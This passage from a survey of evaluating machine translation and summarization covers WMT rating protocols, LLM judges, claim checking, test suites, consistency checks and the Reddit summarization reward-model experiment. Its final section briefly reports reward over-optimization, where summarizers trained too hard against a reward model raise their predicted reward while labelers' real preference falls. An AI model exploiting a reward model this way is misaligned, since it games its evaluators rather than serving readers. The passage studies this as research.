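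WMT adopted ESA for most language pairs in 2024. Raters spent an average of 22 seconds per passage. With about 750 ratings per system, roughly half as many as the year before, the organizers could separate the systems into more groups of statistically different quality. They can't attribute all of this improvement to ESA, because the texts and systems had also changed.

Some arguments for ESA don't fit well with treating the human translation as an ordinary contestant. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues criticize direct assessment for putting the human translation in the second group, because they assume that this translation should be the best. The human reference reached the winning cluster (the top entries that can't be told apart statistically) in 7 of 11 language pairs, which Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues similarly took as a sign that ESA works well. They blamed the Hindi reference itself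 for falling short, with some justification, since an automatic check had already given it a poor score. If researchers choose a protocol partly because it ranks people first, its rankings are weaker evidence of whether machines have overtaken people.

Deliberately damaged translations allow a fairer test, since researchers know in advance which version is worse. In 2024, WMT's organizers inserted random words into some outputs, so that "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Raters gave the damaged version a lower score 96% of the time, which mainly shows that they were paying attention. In *Pearmut*, a paper on annotation software, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) tested three versions of each text, each with more errors than the last. Ten bilingual raters using ESA gave them average scores of 95, 69 and 33. Neither test covers the harder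 case of comparing two very good translations.

### Showing several outputs at once

A rater who sees one translation at a time has little idea what a better one might look like. Contrastive ESA, which WMT used in 2026, shows raters several translations of the same document side by side. Raters still mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100, so the result is an ordinary average, unlike that of a paired comparison. An error in one translation can alert the rater to the same error in the next, and the rater has to read the source only once.

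The scale now moves in steps of 5, with descriptions based on how much work a text still needs. A translation that scores 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, one at 45 to 60 needs substantial revision, and one at 20 or below needs complete retranslation. A text in the wrong language gets 0.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on Japanese translations of 97 English passages by nine systems and one professional. When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, the time per translated passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and raters agreed slightly more. Showing four was slower than showing three. The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. The score differences were small and the test was short, but the results show that changing only the screen layout can change where a human reference ranks.

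A translation's score can also depend on the other translations shown with it. On average, a translation lost about half a point when a stronger one was beside it. The researchers consider this negligible because translations are grouped at random. However, in their results for translations shown three at a time, the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart.

Chance plays a smaller part when organizers choose which outputs to show raters. In 2026, WMT wanted people to judge every submitted system, apart from obviously broken ones, without spending much of the budget on poor ones. It planned to use dynamic sampling, which shows raters the weaker systems less and less often. Pearmut, the software that WMT used, has a version of this that first collects a few ratings of every system, then picks systems with a probability proportional to 1 divided by their current rank. With three systems and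 one output shown at a time, the leader would get 55% of the next ratings, the runner-up 27% and the last 18%. A good system with an unlucky start still gets some ratings, so it can recover.

Zouhar and Kocmi warn that the usual significance tests assume random assignment, so they aren't strictly valid for data collected this way. Pearmut can also put systems of similar quality on the same screen, which gives more information about how they compare. But then the best systems would usually appear next to other strong ones, so the half-point penalty would no longer even out.

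### What WMT now does with human translations

WMT's official ranking doesn't need a reference if people judge every output against the source. In 2026, the organizers acted on this by announcing that many language pairs would have no human reference. For the rest, they encouraged translators to post-edit machine output, though WMT had previously told its reference translators to work from scratch. On a separate page for developers of automatic metrics, WMT described references as an optional input and warned that any it supplied would be post-edited machine translations or pseudo-references.

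In practice, some translations from scratch remained. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built pseudo-references for 16 of the language pairs, ten of which had no human reference of any kind. For the other six, the human evaluation included translations from scratch, post-edited translations or both alongside the systems' outputs.

These changes remove the reference's special status, but they also make it harder to compare machines with people. In the ten pairs without a human translation, the ranking can show which system is best but not whether it beats a competent translator. A post-edited translation doesn't fully solve this, because it is a person's correction of another system's output, and it may be better or worse than what that person would have written alone.

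Even where human translations were included, their rank sometimes depended on how the scores were averaged. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the rankings once with every passage weighted equally and once with every document weighted equally. Translations made from scratch came first both times, but post-edited ones came eighth by passage and second by document, because a spoken document is a single passage while a software document can contain dozens. The researchers take this as evidence that a single human reference doesn't set a fixed upper limit on quality. It also means that organizers need to decide how to average the scores before seeing them.

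The main practical objection is cost. The 2026 evaluation used 383 annotators, who marked more than half a million errors. Few research groups can pay for anything similar. Zouhar and Kocmi checked 82 papers on translation models from major conferences in 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

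## The view that trained metrics and model judges can replace the reference

Reference-free metrics and model judges can now do roughly what expert raters do, which is to compare an output with its source, at a small fraction of the cost of WMT's hundreds of annotators. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry to WMT's 2026 task for automatic scorers that simply asks GPT-5.4 for a score. Scoring the full official test set took 68.2 million tokens (words or word fragments) of input and 10.7 million of output.

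Faulty references also can't affect these reference-free scorers, because they don't take a reference as input. To measure the harm such references do to other metrics, Kim and colleagues swapped the names in some references, so that an exhibition of Vicente Siso's painting became one of Pablo Picasso's, and scored the same outputs against the clean and corrupted versions. Even the two most robust of the five reference-based metrics, MetricX-24 and xCOMET, gave the output a higher score with the corrupted reference in 23% and 27% of segments, respectively. The swapped names also reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine systems.

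Supporters can add that a single program applies the same standard to every text, whereas two teams of MQM raters can differ widely on the same translations. A judge can also improve whenever someone releases a better model, while a finished reference stays the same.

### Training a metric on human scores

A trained metric starts from years of old evaluations. Each item consists of a source $x_i$, an output $y_i$ and the score $s_i$ that a person gave it. Developers take a language model that has already learned from text in many languages, feed it the source and output together, and add a final layer that turns its internal numbers into a single score $f(x_i, y_i)$. They then adjust the model to make the average squared error as small as possible:

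$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i,y_i)-s_i\big)^2$$

Suppose a rater gave 45 to the translation that moves the council's vote to Thursday, and the metric predicts 80. Training lowers the prediction. The data doesn't include the rater's reason, so the metric has to learn how much a wrong day should lower the score from many other rated mistakes and from the information about *mardi* already in the model.

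CometKiwi, a widely used metric from 2022, was trained mostly on direct-assessment scores that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019. MetricX-25 starts from Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and uses ratings from 2015 to 2023. Lavie and colleagues describe its training in two stages. The first uses direct-assessment scores, standardized to remove differences between strict and lenient raters. The second mixes unstandardized direct-assessment scores, rescaled to MQM's range of 0 to 25, with real MQM scores. A label in the input indicates which kind of score to predict.

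Metrics can also learn from comparisons. *PEAR*, by Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, trains a metric to predict which of two translations of the same source is better, and by how much. An extra term in the training objective encourages the predicted difference to change sign when the two translations swap places. On WMT's 2024 data, this metric outperformed closely matched metrics that score one translation at a time.

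### Asking a general-purpose model

Prompted judges need no training on ratings. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann asked GPT models to rate translations without giving them any examples. In three language pairs, the scores matched human MQM ratings better than the metrics in WMT's 2022 task did.

Kocmi and Federmann's next method, *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), has GPT-4 list errors instead of giving a score. The prompt assigns GPT-4 the role of machine translation annotator and includes the same three worked examples for every language pair. The source and the translation follow, with an instruction to list each error with its type and severity. A program then converts the list into a score using MQM-style penalties. If GPT-4 marks "Thursday" as a major error and "vote for" as a minor one, the bridge translation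 gets −6.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) split translation evaluation into three prompts. With the first, GPT-4.1 mini sees the source and the translation and judges meaning. With the second, it sees only the translation and judges fluency, because a model that also sees the source tends to report errors of meaning again. With the third, it checks a whole translated document for names or terms that change. This last prompt changed about a tenth of the scores but not the ranking of the systems. The researchers attribute this partly to the model failing to keep track of names in long documents.

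A prompted judge's standard is easy to change. In early tests, FACET marked "um" and "uh" in speech transcripts as translation errors, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling it to ignore them. Making the same change to a trained metric would probably have required new ratings.

But a model judge may apply different standards even when its prompt stays the same. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges of Chinese writing, found that a model combining several sub-scores into a verdict may average them in one case and let a single one dominate in another. In the study's method, a model sets the weights for each writing task and a program calculates the total. The method's ranking of ten language models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. However, its judges also used a human-written text when they scored content, so this result doesn't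 show that references are unnecessary.

### How WMT checked its own references

In 2024, WMT's organizers used GEMBA-MQM to check the human references they had ordered from translation agencies. Kocmi and colleagues explain that they needed a score with a fixed meaning because they wanted to know whether each set of translations was good, not just which was best. A GEMBA-MQM score of 0 means no errors, and −1 means a single minor error. The table shows the average scores for translations from English and the group each reference reached in the human ranking a few months later.

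| Reference | GEMBA-MQM score | Group in human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | −3.33 | 3 |
| Russian | −2.55 | 1 |
| Chinese | −2.45 | 2 |
| German (A) | −2.18 | 1 |
| Czech | −2.03 | 1 |
| German (B) | −1.80 | 1 |
| Ukrainian | −1.78 | 3 |
| Icelandic | −1.68 | 1 |
| Japanese | −1.68 | 1 |
| Spanish | −1.38 | 1 |

The organizers showed the automatic scores to the agencies with the two lowest results. The Russian agency improved its translations, which later reached the top group. The Hindi agency said its translations were flawless, but human raters then put them in the third group. Here the automatic scores were a better guide to quality than the agencies were.

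GEMBA-MQM gave the Ukrainian reference the fourth-best score in the table, but the reference ended up in the third group of the human ranking. This mismatch may not be entirely due to GEMBA-MQM, because the human ranking is relative, and a decent reference can land in the third group if enough systems are excellent.

German allows a more direct check, because professional translators also rated both references with MQM. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports average penalties of 2.12 for reference A and 1.84 for B, almost exactly what GEMBA-MQM gave them. The match is partly luck, because the two disagreed about B's literary passages. GEMBA-MQM scored these worst of B's four text types, at −2.7, while the translators gave them a penalty of only 0.81, the second-lowest among 19 entries. The translators rated just 27 literary passages, so their figure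 is uncertain too. The check seems good enough to decide which agency to question, but not to settle the argument with that agency.

### What agreement with people means

To measure how well a scorer ranks whole systems, WMT has recently used soft pairwise accuracy, which also considers how sure the scorer and the raters are. For every pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a number $p_{\text{human}}$, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and around 0.5 if they are even. The same test on the automatic scores gives $p_{\text{auto}}$, and the pair earns

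$$1-|p_{\text{human}}-p_{\text{auto}}|$$

If the raters are nearly certain that the first system is better (0.02) and the scorer favors it only slightly (0.40), the pair scores 0.62. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

The realistic minimum score is about 0.5. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues included a dummy metric whose only input is the source. It rates every system equally, yet it scored 0.509, and CometKiwi's 0.526 was barely better. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849, and its score stayed the same on a simpler measure that only counts whether each pair of systems is in the right order. With 20 systems, that would mean agreeing with the raters on about 161 of the 190 pairs.

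The 2025 segment-level measure was the share of translation pairs on which the scorer and the rater agreed about which translation of a passage was better, or agreed that the two were tied. The dummy metric, which labels every pair a tie, scored 0.193, so raters presumably tied about 19% of pairs, and picking the winner by coin flip would score about 0.40. The best reference-free scorer's 0.533 is a modest improvement on that, so it is not a very reliable way for a developer to tell whether one particular translation is better than another.

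Both results can hold for the same judge because averaging reduces random error. If a judge's score for each passage is typically off by 15 points, and these errors are independent, its average over 400 passages is typically off by $15/\sqrt{400}=0.75$ points. But averaging doesn't reduce a consistent preference for one system's style.

### Current figures

*Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team's (2026) report on its translation models, reproduces WMT results in which prompted judges led at both the segment and system levels in 2026. The old reference-based metrics had led at the segment level in 2025. The figures cover eight language pairs.

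| Scorer | Uses a reference? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (prompted) | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (prompted) | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The segment-level column isn't comparable with the 2025 figures because it correlates differences in automatic scores with differences in human scores for translations that raters saw on the same screen. WMT's move to post-edited translations and pseudo-references may also have worsened the results of chrF and COMET-22. Still, the prompted judges' lead at the segment level is large, and it reverses the previous year's result that counted most against this view. The lead doesn't extend to every reference-free scorer, since CometKiwi came last of the eleven in Tencent's table.

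Human raters don't agree perfectly with each other either. Tencent's team had ten annotators, who held or were studying for English degrees, score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts then revised and averaged these scores to make a standard. Tencent's judge, which averages the scores of two language models, picked the same translation as the standard in 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of the ten beat the judge, even though the standard came from their own scores.

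The team also reports that the ten people's scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, against 3.3 for ten runs of the judge. But this compares ten different people with one judge repeating itself, and a judge that scores consistently can still be wrong every time.

Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that prompted open models with under 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings of systems better than human annotators agreed with each other. This can happen because random mistakes by either annotator lower their agreement, while a model judge adds fewer random mistakes of its own.

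People are still clearly better than automatic scorers at finding the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues tested how well scorers find catastrophic translations, which a human rater had given less than 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of these translations that a scorer flags with the share of its flags that are correct. For Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and CometKiwi 55%. For Bhojpuri, where some outputs mixed languages, the second rater reached 78% and the best automatic scorer 67%. A correct reference shows which script the reader wants, which a scorer can't tell from the English source sentence.

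### What the judge must know beyond its ratings

All of these figures measure agreement with ordinary raters, mostly on ordinary outputs. When models write better than people, a judge can replace the reference only if its standard is higher than that of the texts and ratings it learned from.

There is some reason to think that trained metrics and model judges can replace the reference. A metric that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average score that raters would give. The raters' random errors therefore cancel, as translators' do in a model trained to imitate them, and the metric can be more accurate than any single rater. Prompted judges depend less on raters because they draw on all of the model's training data. The experiments on reward models also suggested that recognizing a good text may be easier than writing one.

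But averaging keeps any blind spot that most raters share. Untrained readers missed much of what professionals noticed in the Czech translations, and a metric trained on those readers' ratings would miss it too. The ratings also limit how high a score can go. The best possible MQM result is zero errors, so a metric that predicts MQM scores cannot score a brilliant translation above a merely correct one. Similarity metrics have a ceiling too, but theirs is a perfect match with the reference.

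Trained metrics may not even learn to compare a translation with its source. Another dummy metric in the 2025 test received only the translation, with neither source nor reference, so it could not check whether the meaning was right. It scored 0.494 at the segment level and 0.572 at the system level, and CometKiwi scored lower on both. Much of a metric's agreement with people can therefore come from learning what good translations usually look like. Those patterns may not apply to a system whose writing differs from the training data, and they can mislead when developers have tuned a system to the metric.

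Prompted judges may have a related bias. In the two language pairs that had both post-edited human translations and human translations from scratch, FACET ranked the post-edited ones first and the ones from scratch 15th. Kim and colleagues, writing before the human ratings came out, suggest that FACET either rewards the extra polish of an edited text or penalizes the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. In the rankings that Kanojia and colleagues calculated from those ratings, the translations from scratch came first and the post-edited ones came lower, which favors the second explanation.

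## The view that evaluation should rest on what can be checked

Someone who can't say which of two polished translations is better can often still say whether each gives the right day for a council vote. Judging a whole text may take a reader as skilled as its writer, so researchers who distrust overall verdicts break the judgment into small questions that an ordinary reader or a fairly simple program can answer. Anyone who doubts an answer can check it against the source text, which is hard to do with a score of 85 out of 100.

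Overall scores may also depend less on the source than they should. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers score news summaries from 1 to 5, either with the article in front of them or without it. In a comparison of four systems and the human references, GPT-3 came first both times (3.76 with the article, 3.72 without) and the references came last (2.94 and 2.85). In a small follow-up with four workers, a worker's scores with the article correlated more strongly with that worker's own scores without it (0.40) than with other workers' scores with it (0.19). This suggests that the two sets of scores were similar partly because of workers' own preferences, and not only because good summaries look good even to someone who hasn't read the article.

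### Checking one claim at a time

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues propose counting facts instead. They wrote out each fact in the human reference as a short statement, which they call an *atomic content unit*. Crowd workers then marked which units appeared in a system's summary. If $A$ is the set of units and $A_s$ the ones that the workers found in summary $s$, the score is

$$f(s, A) = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

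Workers agreed far more about single facts than about whole summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.75 for single facts and 0.22 when they scored whole summaries from 1 to 5 with access to the article.

However, these units come from the reference, so the method measures whether a summary includes the facts one writer chose. GPT-3, the workers' favorite, included 27% of the units, the fewest of the four systems. A summary that chooses better facts than the reference loses points.

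Researchers can split the output into claims and check each one against the source. For example, the translation "The council postponed the vote on the new bridge until Thursday" makes three claims: the council postponed a vote, the vote is about the new bridge, and it will take place on Thursday. The French source supports the first two and contradicts the third.

Language models now do much of the work of splitting text into claims and checking them. *MaxIM* (2026) prompts a model to write each claim as a full sentence with a single fact, replace pronouns with nouns, and leave nothing out. The pronoun rule matters because no one can check "It will take place on Thursday" without knowing what "it" is. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 split news summaries into such sentences and labeled each one as supported, contradicted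 or unverifiable. A human annotator accepted 204 of 206 split sentences, and GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who independently labeled some of the same sentences agreed on 87%.

Human texts can go through the same check. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) checks facts from hospital discharge summaries, some by physicians and some by models, against the earlier clinical evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 797 of the facts without seeing the original verdicts and agreed with 88% of them. At that rate, two or three verdicts would be in dispute in a summary with 20 facts, which may be more than the difference between two very good summaries.

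Evaluators who check a summary sentence by sentence also have to combine the verdicts. Summarization benchmarks usually define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but most collect a single human label for the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tests whether people pass a summary if most of it is right. If the source supports two of three sentences, the strict rule gives the summary 0, while averaging gives it 0.67. The researchers had five language models label every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared the scores from both methods with the human verdicts. In two collections, the average matched the human verdicts better for all five models, and in the other two it did so for three of the five. An annotator also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that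 the source did not support 61 of them.

An average score depends on how finely a text is split into claims, and there is no agreed way to do this. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticizes earlier methods because annotators put different amounts into each unit, and Liu, Fabbri and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. The translation with the wrong day scores 67% if a checker finds three claims in it, but 80% if the checker also counts the claims that the council exists and that the bridge is new. The strict rule gives 0 in both cases, but it also gives 0 to a text with ten false claims.

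A summary may include a true fact that its source article doesn't mention. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which compares the factual accuracy of human and model summaries, therefore checks claims against web pages as well as the source. Checking claims by hand is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), people verified claims in model answers from scratch, at about $7.50 per claim. They had to set aside opinions and other statements that are neither true nor false.

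### Test suites

Most sentences in an ordinary test set are easy for a good translation system, so a few serious mistakes barely affect its average score. WMT (2026), in its call for test suites, warns that flaws can be "hidden in the average". A *test suite* is a collection of sentences chosen because they are hard in a known way, with rules for deciding whether a translation passes.

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on 465 items that cover 55 linguistic phenomena. One item is "They shuddered home under the hailstorm". A Russian translation in which the people trudged home through the hail, huddled against the cold, passes, but a literal one in which they returned home trembling fails. For each item, linguists had written patterns to match the right and wrong translations they expected. On average, these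 patterns couldn't settle 45% of a system's outputs, so annotators judged those.

The researchers reported that ten of the best systems at WMT 2025 passed between 83.7% and 93.1% of the items. Yandex's system shared first place, though it had ranked eighth in WMT's human evaluation. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had ranked second in the human evaluation, placed in the middle group with GPT-4.1. Idioms and other fixed expressions were the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 80.4%, and ambiguous words were the easiest, at 97.0%.

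A developer can learn from these results what to fix, which an overall score can't show. The results are less useful for judging how good a system is. Some categories are tiny. The widest gap between systems, 100% against 42.9% on verb meaning, is seven correct items against three. Every item also counts the same, however rarely the difficulty it tests comes up in real texts. The suite was used to score 42 systems but no human translators, so no one knows what a professional would get.

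The pass mark also involves more judgment than it appears to. The annotators rejected some grammatical translations for following the English too closely, and they decided disputed cases partly by what other systems had achieved. Each annotator judged different outputs, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement between them.

### Consistency checks

Claim checking and test suites both require someone to know what a right answer looks like. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a way to find errors without this knowledge. The evaluator gives a model $f$ several related inputs and checks whether its answers fit together. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the rule is

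$$\text{if } P(a, b), \text{ then } Q\big(f(a), f(b)\big)$$

Here $P$ is a relation between the inputs, and $Q$ is a relation that the correct answers must then have.

Suppose that before the 2026 World Cup, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the second probability has to be at least as high as the first. An evaluator who knows nothing about the teams can tell that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one, and that the two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points.

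The same idea works for translation. An evaluator could take the French sentence about the council and make a second version with *jeudi* in place of *mardi*. If a system writes "Thursday" in both translations, one of them must be wrong, and the evaluator only needs to know that the two French words mean different days.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. But in a test of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation, which runs from −1 to 1, by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them (0.09%). In another position, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. An amateur could therefore see that some of the program's evaluations were wrong, even though no person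 could match its play.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. Prompting it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but rephrasing a question then changed the forecast by more than 20 points in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%. So a developer who trains a model to pass one check can't assume that it will do better on another.

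Consistency is also far from proof of correctness. A translation system that always swaps Tuesday and Thursday passes the weekday check. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) ranks translation models by consistency, without references, and at least four of its six models placed close to their WMT 2024 rankings. This is encouraging, but six models are too few to prove much.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models may be worse in some respects. They had ten models produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and later asked each model whether its own output had that property. Models whose answers matched their earlier outputs more often also repeated more mistakes from a physician-confirmed list, even after the researchers accounted for medical test scores. The link held between models but not between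 concepts within one model, and with ten models it may have other causes. For example, a model that tends to answer yes would approve its own output whether or not it was right. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

People checking a long text will miss things. A model can help by suggesting possible flaws, so that the person only has to decide whether each suggestion is right. In one example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique identifies the setting as a video game. A reader can confirm this from the story's last words, which name the king as "Minecraft Steve".

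Researchers at OpenAI gave labelers long passages and summaries that covered one aspect of each passage. Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had planted a subtle flaw. Labelers looked for as many flaws as they could, alone or with eight critiques from a model. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, close to the 73% for unassisted labelers, so the assisted labelers did not just accept whatever the model suggested.

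Help also changed how labelers judged summaries with no planted flaw. The share of the model's summaries they criticized rose from 54% without help to 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Many of the extra criticisms were minor, but the unassisted ratings had clearly been too generous.

In 2022, the model's critiques were still less helpful than human ones, but at least one later study found the reverse. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) compares critiques of plans for behavioral experiments, and model critiques received average ratings of 2.31 and 2.44 for importance and validity, against 1.53 for human critiques. Four of the study's authors gave the ratings, so an independent test would be more convincing. Models can also catch errors that human checkers missed. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini's outputs to re-examine 100 human annotations of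 research papers and found that 26% were wrong, although the annotations had passed quality control.

A model's help can mislead evaluators if the model chooses what they check. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators picked the better of two answers in 100 cases, using a list of criteria. They chose correctly 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but 61% of the time with criteria from Gemini, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A labeler can reject a bad critique after looking at the text, losing some time. A bad list of criteria is harder to notice, because every item may be easy to check but irrelevant to which answer is better.

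### Whether readers can use the text

Translations and summaries serve a purpose, so researchers can test whether they achieve it. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites studies going back to 1993 that judged translations by comprehension questions. Most researchers gave this up because writing the questions and checking the answers took too much work.

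Fernandes and colleagues have language models do that work. One model writes questions about a passage. A model then answers each question twice, once from the translation and once from the source or a reference, and a program scores how well the two answers match. If $Q$ is the set of questions, $a_q$ the answer from the original and $\hat a_q$ the answer from the translation, the translation's score is the average match $\rho$:

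$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \rho(\hat a_q, a_q)$$

For "When will the council vote?", the French sentence gives Tuesday and the faulty translation gives Thursday, so the translation loses points.

The researchers also tried the method on passages from novels, where experts had chosen between a human translation and one by Google Translate. The method agreed with the experts in 40% to 59% of cases, depending on the language and the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. GEMBA-MQM, which lists errors, did little better, at 33% to 62%. Perhaps both translations conveyed the facts, and the experts chose on other grounds.

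Image captions suit this approach well. In *CaptionQA* (2025), a model that sees only the captions answers 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. *CapProbe* (2026) adds the option "not mentioned", which gives a rough way to tell omissions from errors. If a photograph shows a red bicycle and the question asks about its color, a caption that just mentions a bicycle should lead to "not mentioned", while a caption that describes a blue bicycle leads to a wrong answer.

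Every result depends on the choice of questions. A summary written without knowing what the reader needs may leave it out, and *COSMIC* (2024) points out that it is hard to identify the relevant tasks in advance. The answers used for scoring can also be wrong, and the answer keys of some benchmarks contain errors.

Models are also poor stand-ins for readers when a text is hard to read, because they may extract an answer from a sentence that a person would give up on. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that model-written summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than human ones, and even than the original abstracts, on formulas that use features such as sentence length and syllable count. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict reading times for 496 articles and their machine rewrites. The predicted time for the rewrites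 was slightly lower in total, because they were shorter, but higher per word. Whether real readers understand less or tire sooner remains untested.

### What the checks leave out

The main objection to this view is that a text can pass every check and still be bad. The human summary of the Reddit post about a first date is an example. The post supports each claim in the summary (the first date, the three-year relationship and the trip to the beach), and the summary misleads only because it runs the first two together. A checker who splits the sentence into single facts would probably miss this error.

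Checking claims against the source also does not show which claims belong in a summary. For example, "The poster is twenty years old" is true but useless. To penalize it, someone has to decide what matters, and a list of important facts is another form of human reference. What matters may also differ from reader to reader, so *Information Satisfaction* (2026) has separate ratings for whether a summary covers the key information and whether it is useful to a particular person with a particular background.

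Supporters can reply that the checks can serve as minimum requirements even if they don't add up to quality. A translation with the wrong weekday would then fail however well it reads. This use is sensible, and it works even when the translation is better written than anything the checker could produce, but it doesn't rank the texts that pass.

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate the openings of 15 recent novels into English. Other agents reviewed each passage for faithfulness and literary quality and sent it back if they found major problems, for a limited number of rounds. Fifteen keen readers compared the results with the published human translations. When they read passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons. After reading whole excerpts of about 8,000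 words, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. Readers praised the human translations for sounding natural and drawing them into the story, and often described the machine versions as perfectly readable.

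## Did summarization models beat good references or poor ones?

The claim that models outperform people at summarization goes back largely to the Reddit experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, which used the posters' own summaries as references. Several later studies took their references from news websites. Neither the Reddit users nor the journalists were trying to meet the judges' standard.

### The Reddit experiment

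The researchers started with about three million Reddit posts that had a summary labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They kept only posts from forums that a general reader can follow, with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, or roughly 20 to 35 words. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The length limits removed many weak references, because very short ones were usually poor. So the models were compared with somewhat better summaries than Reddit users typically write.

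A summary counted as good if it faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. The researchers hired labelers by the hour, trained them on shared examples and dismissed those who did worst. Before comparing two summaries, a labeler read each one without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This step could expose misleading summaries, such as the reference about the first date. The labeler then read the post and picked the better summary.

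After each batch of comparisons, the researchers trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, used it to train new summarizers, and sent their summaries to the labelers. They collected 64,832 comparisons in total. When one summary's reward is 1 point higher than another's, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%.

The final step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out summaries and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. A summary $y$ of a post $x$ earned

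$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the imitation model it started as. The second term is the penalty for drift, and the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.05. Suppose training has made a 30-token summary $e^{20}$ times more probable than at the start, which requires slightly less than doubling each token's probability. The penalty is then $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ point. The change increases the overall reward only if the reward model predicts that the new summary would beat the old one at least 73% of the time.

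The model that won 61% of its comparisons with the references had 1.3 billion parameters, and one with 6.7 billion won about 70%. When labelers rated summaries one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7, they gave a 7 for overall quality to 45% of the larger model's summaries and 23% of the references.

Part of this lead came from length. Both models had learned to write close to the 48-token limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula to the labelers' choices, in which every system has a strength $s$ and its summaries a length $\ell$:

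$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + c\,\log(\ell_A/\ell_B)\big)$$

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the rest estimates how often A would win. With this adjustment, the larger model's win rate fell to about 65%, so length explains roughly a quarter of its lead over 50%.

No formula corrects for the models' other advantage, which was training on the preferences of the same pool of labelers who later judged them. The Reddit users who wrote the references had never seen the labelers' instructions. Someone who had read them might have written a quite different summary.

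### What happened when the reward went too far

The researchers also trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drift. At first, the labelers liked the summaries more. With further training, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' judgments.

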